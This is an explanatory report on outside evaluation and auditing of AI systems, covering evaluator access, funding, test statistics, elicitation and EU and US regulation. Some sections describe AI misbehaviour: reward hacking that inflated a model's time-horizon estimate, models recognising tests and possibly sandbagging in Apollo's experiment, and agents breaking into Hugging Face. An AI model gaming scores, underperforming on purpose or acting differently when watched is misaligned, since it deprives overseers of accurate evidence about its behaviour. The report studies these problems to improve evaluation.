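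Companies have serious reasons for limiting access and publication. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information would help malicious people, and that other details, such as how it trains its models and how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. A detailed account of how to get past a safety filter is useful to criminals as well as evaluators. Evaluators working inside a company may also come across secrets unrelated to their assessment. Charnock and colleagues add that developers may fear legal trouble if an evaluator uncovers wrongdoing, because a court could order the evaluator to disclose what it knows.

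Some of these concerns justify a delay rather than a permanent redaction. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published principles for outside assessments that would give companies time to fix a problem before the evaluator made it public. Security researchers already handle software flaws this way. A good agreement would set a deadline, because a company with unlimited time to fix a fault can suppress the finding without using a veto.

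Working in the company's offices also protects its secrets, since evaluators don't have to take documents away. But it exposes the evaluator's methods to the company. If OpenAI's staff could see Transluce's test questions, they could train the next model to answer them well. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments where the company can't watch or influence the tests. So far, one such system has worked only on small models that aren't used in real products.

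Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. A company could refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it would have to share with the evaluator. It could redact information that met a narrow definition of "sensitive", but the evaluator would keep control of the text and tell readers whether the redactions mattered. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Under these terms, Anthropic could probably still have removed much of what it redacted from METR's November assessment, since it gave confidentiality as its reason.

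### Pooled fees, accreditation and auditing the auditors

Proposals to make evaluators less dependent on companies tend to resemble parts of the Gujarat experiment. With pooled funding, every developer would pay into one fund, and an independent body would use the money to hire evaluators, so a company could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. Brundage and colleagues do not settle on a payment model, but they call for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 and above they would not allow a company to pay its own auditor.

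A company that dislikes an evaluator's report can stop contributing to a voluntary pool. The body that runs the pool also needs to be independent of the companies that fund it. If their representatives sat on its board, the companies would regain the influence they had when they paid evaluators directly. Donations from philanthropists avoid this dependence on the companies, but donors can also withdraw, and they may care about some risks far more than others.

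Pooled funding also doesn't improve evaluators' access. To address this, Brundage and colleagues suggest a practice from financial auditing. If a company refuses to provide information without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it in the conclusions. Transluce's right to publish OpenAI's refusals is a step in this direction, but readers still have to decide what each refusal means.

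Accreditation would set standards for evaluators' skill and conduct. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several levels and separate endorsements for specialities, so that an expert in computer security would not automatically qualify to judge biological risks. Lead auditors could not own shares in a company they audit, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before working on related audits. Strict rules could exclude many of the few people who know enough to do the work. As a compromise, recent employees of AI companies might do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

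Companies would find it harder to shop for a lenient evaluator if every accredited one worked on the same published terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has produced a standard, AEF-1, that bars payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Transluce plans to use it to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI. But Gujarat's auditors already needed official approval before the experiment began, and that had not kept their reports honest. Somebody has to repeat some of the work to find out whether a particular report is accurate, because a certificate shows only that the evaluator was once qualified.

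A separate body could audit the evaluators. The American model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an evaluator's accreditation. Its inspectors could read the full reports from a sample of finished evaluations and repeat selected tests, much as the technical staff in Gujarat repeated the pollution readings.

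Such a body could also help with redactions. An inspector who had seen the unredacted version of METR's November assessment could tell the public whether the missing evidence supported the conclusion, without revealing it. Readers would then have a second opinion from someone who did not depend on Anthropic for future access. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that the new body would inspect, which makes their support somewhat more credible. But the inspectors would need confidential material from AI companies, and unless the law gave them a right to see it, they would have to ask the companies for permission, as METR does now.

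## From test results to conclusions about a deployed system

An inspector who repeats an evaluator's tests can confirm the scores, but the scores cover only how one version of the system answered the evaluator's questions. People who rely on an evaluation want to know how the system will behave when other people use it for their own purposes. Every evaluator has to infer that behavior from the test results, whether they work for the company or are an outsider with complete freedom to publish.

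### What 300 clean tests can rule out

Statistics can deal with one part of the problem, which is that an evaluator sees only a sample. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through one test without failing is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n unrelated tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who has seen no failures in n tests can work out how high p could be before such a clean result became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5 per cent, so the evaluator solves

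(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1 per cent. At that rate, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The rule also explains why the 1,000 safe answers in the earlier example could not exclude a failure rate of 0.3 per cent.

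The bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate. The system may never fail, but 300 tests are too few to show that. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. An evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure to rule out a rate above one in a million. This is one reason evaluators of rare and catastrophic dangers look at what a model is able to do instead of relying on counts of failures. METR did this when it considered the "means" for a rogue deployment.

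### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three works only if the tests are a random sample of real use and are statistically independent of each other, and evaluators can rarely meet either condition.

A bank's chatbot might answer every ordinary question about accounts correctly but get 40 per cent of questions about a dead relative's account wrong. If these make up 5 per cent of what customers ask, the chatbot fails 2 per cent of the time. An evaluator who runs 300 tests about ordinary accounts will see no failures and report an upper bound of 1 per cent, half the true rate. With 3,000 tests of the same kind, the evaluator would report 0.1 per cent, even further below the true rate. In a real case where test results did not carry over to deployment, Epic's sepsis model did much worse at Michigan than in the company's own evaluation.

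Tests can also repeat each other. An evaluator might produce 300 tests by writing 30 versions of each of ten questions. If a system that gets one version right always gets the other 29 right, the evaluator has in effect run only ten tests, and the upper bound is 26 per cent. The rule of three gives 30 per cent because it is less accurate when n is small. In practice the upper bound is between 1 and 26 per cent, depending on how alike the versions are.

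### Elicitation and test budgets

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to draw out its strongest performance or worst behaviour. For long tasks, a model needs a harness, software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long computer security tasks when the harness preserved relevant earlier material as the work went on. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model.

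Test results also depend on how many tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, the model is allowed to use. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, of what AI can do on simulated computer networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. A score at 10 million tokens would have been correct for that limit, but poor evidence that the model could not do the task. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

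A low success rate can sound more reassuring than it should. If a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of 20 and each attempt costs $20, a success costs $400 on average. Many criminals could afford that, so OpenAI suggests that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate.

More effort does not always make a test more informative. An evaluator who wants to know whether criminals could misuse a model should allow it the tools and money that criminals might have, because a weaker test could make a dangerous model look safe. But a hospital that is buying a chatbot should test it with the settings its staff will use. A test with ten times the budget might show better performance than the staff would get. Someone comparing two models needs to test both under the same conditions, even if neither performs at its best under them.

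OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to state which kind of claim their tests can support and to describe the harness and budget. It cites METR as a good example. When METR added tasks to its standard set and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models on the new setup. Otherwise, readers might have mistaken the effects of the new tasks and software for progress in the models.

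### Credit for shortcuts

Some high scores come from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work, for example by finding a file that contains the answers. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. GPT-5.4's results at first implied a horizon of about 13 hours, according to OpenAI. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. When METR no longer counted these as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

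The lower figure is a better guide for customers, because a company that asks for working software gains nothing from a program that only satisfies the scoring. It may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some tasks properly if it had not found a shortcut. Both figures belong in the report because the gap between them is evidence of how the model behaves and lets readers see how far the estimate depends on the reviewers' judgement.

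Faulty questions also distort scores. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote questions that most people find easy. In a late quality check, they discarded 115 of 251 groups of questions because of ambiguous wording, incorrect reference answers and similar faults. They keep most of the final set private, because a model that has seen the answers during training can score well from memory.

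The right way to score a refusal depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a model refuses to answer questions about dangerous chemistry, its low score may hide an ability that someone could bring out by other means. If it refuses to count the mugs in a photograph, the refusal is a failure because the customer has to count them another way. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures for this reason.

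### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators usually assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability.

Apollo Research looked for the second problem in GPT-5.5. As OpenAI describes the experiment, Apollo created a situation in which the model understood that high scores might lead the developer to block its release or train the ability out of it, which could have given it a reason to answer incorrectly. GPT-5.5 still scored 100 per cent on two versions of a question-answering test and 99.6 per cent on another task.

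Apollo also read GPT-5.5's written reasoning. In 52 per cent of the samples from this situation, it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). It found none in the comparison samples. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it is honest or because it recognised the temptation as a test, and the scores alone don't show which.

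If an evaluator ran 300 tests without a failure but set aside 52 per cent of them because the model seemed to suspect it was being tested, 144 would remain. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate would then rise from roughly 1 per cent to 2 per cent. This estimate assumes that a model that does not mention being tested has not noticed. If a model recognised every test and behaved well only then, no number of tests would show how it behaves in use.

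Evaluators therefore need to see a model's reasoning as well as its answers. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to this reasoning in evaluations since GPT-5. An outsider with access only to the public product would have seen Apollo's reassuring scores and had no reason to doubt them.

### Right once and right every time

Published scores usually give the share of questions that a model gets right on one try. Kelly and colleagues at Google wanted to know how consistently models get easy questions right. They used 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers put every question to each of 18 models six times. They calculated each model's chance of being right on one try and its chance of being right on all 16 tries if it answered each question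 in a group four times.

The five best models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on one try but averaged 85.8 per cent when all 16 tries had to succeed. The last column below shows the one-try score raised to the power of 16, which is the expected result if every try had the same chance of success and none affected another.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, if tries were unrelated |
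|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and more than 29 points behind on 16 tries. A company that lets a model process invoices unattended will notice the difference, but a person who reads every answer and can ask again may hardly notice it.

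All four models did better than the figures in the last column because their failures were concentrated on certain questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. An evaluator therefore learns less from repeating a question than from asking a new one, and should not count repeats as separate tests in the rule of three.

Success on one question is a poor guide to success on a close variant. In one group of four questions about the position of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions produced only 11 wrong answers in 324 tries. An evaluator who chose only one of those three would have seen a failure rate of about 3 per cent and missed the variant with a rate of 72 per cent.

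These figures do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. This makes the set harder for models than a typical collection of easy questions. Individual human testers also made mistakes. They were right 90.8 per cent of the time on the original questions that stayed in the set, although the researchers had already removed the questions people found hardest.

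The researchers also varied how much the models reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 tries right 67.6 per cent of the time at its highest setting and 35.3 per cent at a low one. A business that read the first figure but chose the cheaper setting would get a much less reliable system under the same model name.

### Voting questions and the developer interface

A dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026 was about whether the evaluators had tested the system that people use. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers seven AI services. The non-profit commissioned the research from the consultancy Dewey Digital. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. These included the 5.9 per cent of all answers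 that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate on these questions was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Programmers use this interface to connect a model to their own software, whereas most voters use Anthropic's website or app. The non-profit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface.

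Companies have raised the same objection before. AI Democracy Projects (2024) also used developer interfaces to test AI models on questions voters might ask, and expert raters judged half of the answers inaccurate. One answer from Meta's Llama 2 described a nonexistent service that let Californians vote by text message. The researchers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that such interfaces do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots. A Meta spokesperson responded that "Llama 2 is a model for developers" and that the public would not use it to ask about elections.

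Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because the deployed system includes safeguards as well as the model. But anyone can test it by putting the same questions to both interfaces on the same day. If the non-profit's web results were comparable, missing safeguards do not explain most of Claude's errors. The strength of this reply depends on the size of the second test. If the website gave 100 answers and 33 were wrong, the margin of error would be about nine points either way, so the website could still be noticeably better or worse than the developer interface. The developer interface result also matters in its own right, because other companies build products on that interface and may not add their own safeguards.

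The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to reflect what voters were looking for, but people may ask a chatbot different things. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 per cent of US conversations in the company's consumer app concerned elections or voting, and people often asked questions such as where a candidate stood on an issue. Anthropic could use these conversations to build a more representative test, but outsiders could do so only if the company shared them.

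Claude was also changing while the researchers were testing it. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it would add official voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan non-profit, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. The error rates for Claude and Copilot may have been accurate in early October but no longer accurate by election day. It would take another test, not just the companies' announcements, to show that the answers improved.

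### How findings expire

The clearest reason for a finding to go out of date is that the company has replaced the model. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions. Before they began the final tests, Google withdrew that model and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A business whose software still requested the old model would have received answers from the new one, perhaps without anyone noticing. An old finding can also understate how well the new model performs. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 tries right 49.7 per cent of the time, while Fable 5.2 did so 73.7 per cent of the time.

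Changes to the software around a model can make old results wrong in either direction. The results may be too pessimistic if the company adds a source of official voting information, and too optimistic if it relaxes a filter because customers complain about refusals.

A system may make more mistakes after testing even if the company changes nothing, because people may start using it for different tasks. For example, a chatbot might make a serious mistake in 0.1 per cent of office tasks and 5 per cent of medical questions. If medical questions make up 1 per cent of its use and office tasks the rest, it makes about 1,490 serious mistakes in a million uses. If it becomes popular with patients and the medical share rises to 20 per cent, it makes about 10,800. An evaluator who repeated the original test would get the original score and miss this sevenfold increase. Such shifts in use are common.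 Anthropic, for instance, expected the share of questions about politics and elections to increase as election day approached.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

### Keeping a finding current

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to write down the assumptions behind each finding as validity conditions, so that the finding lapses automatically when one of them stops being true. The evaluator of the imaginary hiring tool could say in its scope statement that the result applies only to employers that interview the top fifth of applicants. If an employer started interviewing only the top tenth, it would know the evaluator's ratio no longer applied. Conditions are useful only if somebody can check them. A condition such as "the system has not changed significantly" would leave the company to decide which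 changes are significant.

An event-triggered review is a new examination after an important event, such as a major release or a serious incident. The investigation at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face was one example. These reviews focus effort on the times when an old finding is most likely to be wrong. They will miss gradual changes, such as a slow increase in medical questions, unless the auditor has set in advance a level that triggers a review.

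Monitoring can pick up some gradual changes because it continues while people use the system. It also provides far more cases than any test. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses would probably not appear in 300 tests, but it should happen about ten times in a million uses. Someone still has to notice these failures, and checking a small sample of uses is a good way to detect common failures but not rare ones. If a company checks 1 per cent of those uses and recognises half of the failures in them, it has about a 95 per cent chance of missing all ten. If the failure rate rose to 1 per cent, the same monitoring would find about 50 cases.

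Outsiders can monitor public products too. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending queries to Google over 40 days in March and April to study AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search results. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuing scrutiny of what AI systems tell people about politics, so that policymakers and the public can understand the effects and have a say in them. Outsiders can publish what they find, but they see only the answers to their own questions, not what other users ask. The company can see that, but has less reason to publish an embarrassing trend.

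Incident reports come from people who have run into a failure, so they can reveal problems that no evaluator thought to test. They are a poor measure of how often a system fails, because failures can go unreported. For example, a voter who receives the wrong deadline from a chatbot may blame the election office. If one failure in a thousand is reported, a system that fails 10,000 times in a million uses will produce ten reports, and the company could describe that as ten complaints in a million uses.

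Even one well-documented incident report can show that an earlier conclusion was wrong, provided the report reaches the evaluator. A company that receives the report privately may fix the fault and go on citing the old evaluation. Evaluators can guard against this by stating that their conclusions remain valid only if the company promptly tells them about serious incidents.

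## Where the law accepts self-assessment and where it requires an outside evaluator

Most official rules that call for an AI system to be evaluated let the company do the evaluation itself. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for such rules in the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including the UK, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They call these "middle powers" because none is home to a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. By 30 July 2026 they had found 136 provisions on evaluation. Ninety allow self-assessment and 30 allow evaluation by an independent third party, with some offering a choice between the two.

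The count shows how often governments write about each kind of evaluation, which may differ from how often those evaluations happen. A sentence in a strategy paper counts as much as an article of a statute, and a government that publishes many documents gets a high total. New South Wales alone accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 provisions. Only six of the 136 provisions are binding law, and only two of those, in the EU's AI Act and South Korea's Framework Act of 2025, require the company that built a model to evaluate it.

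When governments ask for outside evaluation, they often base the requirement on older rules about banking or personal data. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. It can insist on this because it already supervises those institutions. But a security review won't show whether a lender's software treats applicants fairly.

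Thirty provisions assign evaluation to a national authority, usually one with little power. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot make a company change a model based on its findings. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, and the EU's is the only one that can act on its findings.

Most of the provisions also name a kind of test without giving a threshold, a benchmark or a definition of failure. A company that assesses itself under such a provision has to choose its own pass mark, so only the choice of what to test is independent of the company.

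### Two routes to the European market

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses both self-assessment and outside evaluation and states when each applies. Its strictest rules for AI products apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, employment, education and law enforcement. The second is AI that affects the safety of products covered by existing laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices.

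Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the legal requirements. These cover bias, accuracy, robustness, security against attack and transparency, among other things. The Act sets out two main ways to do this assessment.

The first is internal control, in which the company makes three checks with no outsider involved. Under *Annex VI*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that the documentation matches how it designed and developed the system and how it will monitor the system after sale.

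The second route involves a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it can get full access to the company's training and testing data, where relevant, and can demand more evidence. If the notified body is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It gets access to the trained model only after all other reasonable ways to verify conformity have proved insufficient. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and then carries out periodic audits.

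The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out which systems take which route.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Employment, education, law enforcement and the other Annex III uses apart from biometrics | The company |
| Biometrics, if the company has fully applied the official standards | The company or a notified body, as the company prefers |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body |
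| AI in products such as toys and medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, with the AI requirements added |

The imaginary hiring company would therefore assess itself. It could not replace the Act's requirements with easier ones, but it could still test its software on the applications of one unusual client, as it did in the earlier example. New York City's Local Law 144 takes nearly the opposite approach, requiring an outside auditor but asking for little more than ratios. The European company has to assess many more properties of its software, but its customers have to trust the company's own assessment.

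A public authority can still investigate after the product goes on sale and penalise a company whose assessment turns out to be wrong. This gives the company a reason to be careful, but New York's experience suggests that an authority can easily miss violations if it waits for complaints.

The European Commission can also require assessment by a notified body for the other Annex III uses without a new act of parliament. Before doing so, it has to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

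### Who picks the notified body

A notified body has better access than many of the evaluators that AI developers invite voluntarily, and it can refuse a certificate. But the company normally chooses the notified body and pays for the assessment, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. As a safeguard against shopping around, the Act requires the company to declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, but the company can still pick the one with the most lenient reputation.

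In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* made the European Commission's AI Office responsible for outside assessments of a few high-risk systems, including some that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its behalf and can take the work away if the notified body does it badly. The company still pays the notified body directly.

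Changing only how notified bodies are selected probably helps, because a notified body that wants more of this work now has to satisfy the Commission. But the change will affect few companies, because most Annex III systems do not need a notified body and the new arrangement excludes AI in the products covered by Annex I.

When a biometric system is intended for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority acts in place of the notified body, so the company cannot choose its assessor.

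### What a harmonised standard does

The Act's requirements are broad, and European standards organisations are supposed to turn them into detailed instructions. Such a document becomes a harmonised standard once the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal. If a company follows the standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

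Suppose a standard for hiring software called for testing it on applications from at least ten employers and reporting results separately for men and women. If a company followed the standard, its method would be presumed adequate, and an authority that disagreed would have to show what was wrong with it. The presumption would cover only the subjects in the standard. If the standard omitted security, the presumption would not help the company if a thief stole the applicants' data.

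For biometrics, who does the assessment also depends on standards. A company that has fully applied them may assess itself. If no standard exists, or the company has applied only part of one, it generally has to use a notified body. The reason seems to be that a detailed standard leaves the company less room to judge its own system favourably. This is sensible but incomplete, because a company can follow a detailed standard carelessly and outsiders might not notice.

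Under this rule, if a standard is missing, the maker of a facial recognition system has to go to an outside evaluator, but the maker of a hiring tool still assesses itself. The hiring tool's maker must also decide for itself what the broad requirements mean, so it oddly gets more discretion when the criteria are less clear.

Manufacturers of ordinary products face a stricter condition. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it has applied the standards for that product. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do so only if it has also followed standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's main requirements for AI. The European Union clarified in 2026 that adding AI does not by itself require such a manufacturer to use a notified body.

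### Deadlines in 2027 and 2028

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The law firm Cooley lists the original deadlines as 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The 2026 amendments moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act relies on.

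A company can also avoid the new rules for some time by selling its product early. The Act will cover a system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. If one company starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and another starts selling a similar one in January 2028, only the second must complete an assessment before selling. The first could keep selling an unchanged product to private employers for years, and it would have a reason to describe every update as minor. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

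Once the rules apply, a company will need a new conformity assessment whenever it substantially modifies a high-risk system. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the company described in advance do not count as substantial. Under internal control, the company is usually the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

The delay also gives notified bodies time to prepare. Those that already assess medical devices or other regulated products may also check the AI requirements if an authority has examined certain aspects of their competence and independence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act itself. This arrangement makes more assessors available but does not ensure that they are equally skilled, since an organisation that has spent decades testing devices may know little about machine learning.

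### The Code of Practice and its two exceptions

General-purpose models have separate rules, which took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary might, but it does not require an outsider to take part. The Commission could begin enforcing these rules a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

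The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign it promise to test their models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. These evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, and the developer must not control their conclusions. The Code sets no numerical limit on the share of an evaluator's income that may come from one developer, so signatories and the AI Office will have to decide when a large contract amounts to dependence.

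The terms of access address several complaints from outside evaluators. Signatories promise adequate time, information and computing power. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Where appropriate, evaluators should be able to read a model's written reasoning and test the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

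A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two cases. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model on the risk in question. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The signatory must also know of no other change that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

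A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could reasonably qualify, but a flagship model that is much better at biology should not. However, the developer makes the comparison, and the reference model may never have had an outside evaluation. Any model on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

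The other exception applies when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European technology policy think tank, proposed almost the same exception during the drafting, with a four-week search, but as the only exception.

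The Code also lets each developer write the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, even when outsiders do the testing. Every signatory must consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But if an outside evaluator found that a model gives considerable help to a novice who wants to make a weapon, the developer would compare that result with a limit it had set itself.

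Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, but developers that do not sign can show compliance in another way. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, so officials will check a commitment that companies made voluntarily. But the Code does not give signatories the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard provides.

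### California, New York and Illinois

American states have mostly asked developers to state their own safety rules and follow them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, as Schwab and colleagues note. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The law lists subjects the framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous abilities and the use of outside assessors, but the developer sets the thresholds.

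California's SB 53 does not require an outside evaluation. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing the risks, and a developer that used none can comply by reporting that. The state's attorney general can sue a developer for violating the law, but nobody routinely repeats the developer's tests.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). As in California, these developers must publish safety frameworks, so the law holds them mainly to their own commitments. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's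 annual revenue.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the other two laws, but from 2028 it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require this.

An annual audit can uncover a broken promise that a developer would not have admitted. What else it can show depends on the standard the auditor applies. Suppose one company promises in its framework to get an outside test for biological dangers before every release, but skips the test once. Another promises to consider outside tests "where appropriate" and never commissions any. An auditor who checks only whether each company kept to its own framework would criticise the first and pass the second, although the first has done far more outside testing.

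A law that judges companies by their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks discourages this, because customers and journalists can compare them and ask why one is so vague. Legislators could address the problem more directly by requiring an outside test, but they would then have to specify what it covers and keep that specification up to date.

### Testing by the federal government

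The US government also examines some models before release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

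Government testers have an advantage over METR or Apollo Research, since a company that refuses to cooperate may have to deal with other parts of the same government. But the public learns little from the government's tests. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the criteria are sensible, or treat a model's release as evidence that the model met them.

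### Should outside audits be compulsory?

In 2024 NTIA saw strong arguments for compulsory audits of AI systems that pose a high risk to people's rights or safety, but thought that requiring them for every such system might not yet be feasible because AI auditing was immature. It suggested that some requirements might need to start later. Illinois has since taken this approach, leaving more than a year between its law taking effect and the first audits.

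Cost is a serious objection to requiring outside audits of small companies, but a weak one for the largest. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most basic audit would cost a frontier developer with $500 million in revenue between 0.06 and 0.12 per cent of that sum. The much narrower audit that pymetrics paid for would cost a company with $2 million in revenue more than 5 per cent of it. A legislator can limit the burden with a revenue threshold, as New York does. But small companies can also sell harmful products, and a biased hiring tool harms the people it rejects whatever the size of its maker.

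Delay may matter more than fees to a leading developer. The Code of Practice suggests 20 business days for an evaluation, or about 28 calendar days. If a company releases a major model every 110 days, that is about a quarter of the time between releases. Evaluators could do some of the work while the company finishes the model, but they would then be testing a slightly different model from the one customers get.

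The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. If a law suddenly required hundreds of audits, companies would have to hire people who lacked the skills, and readers might trust their reports too much. But few people will train as AI auditors or start an audit firm unless they expect to find clients. NTIA thought legal requirements would help the profession mature. Interface made a similar argument for making outside assessment the default, and said the AI Office should accredit the assessors.

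An exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator is therefore useful at first, but it could preserve the shortage if it lasts too long, because potential evaluators would see too little demand while developers kept reporting that nobody suitable was available. The EU could help by publishing how often signatories use the exception and for which dangers, so that new evaluators know where they are needed.

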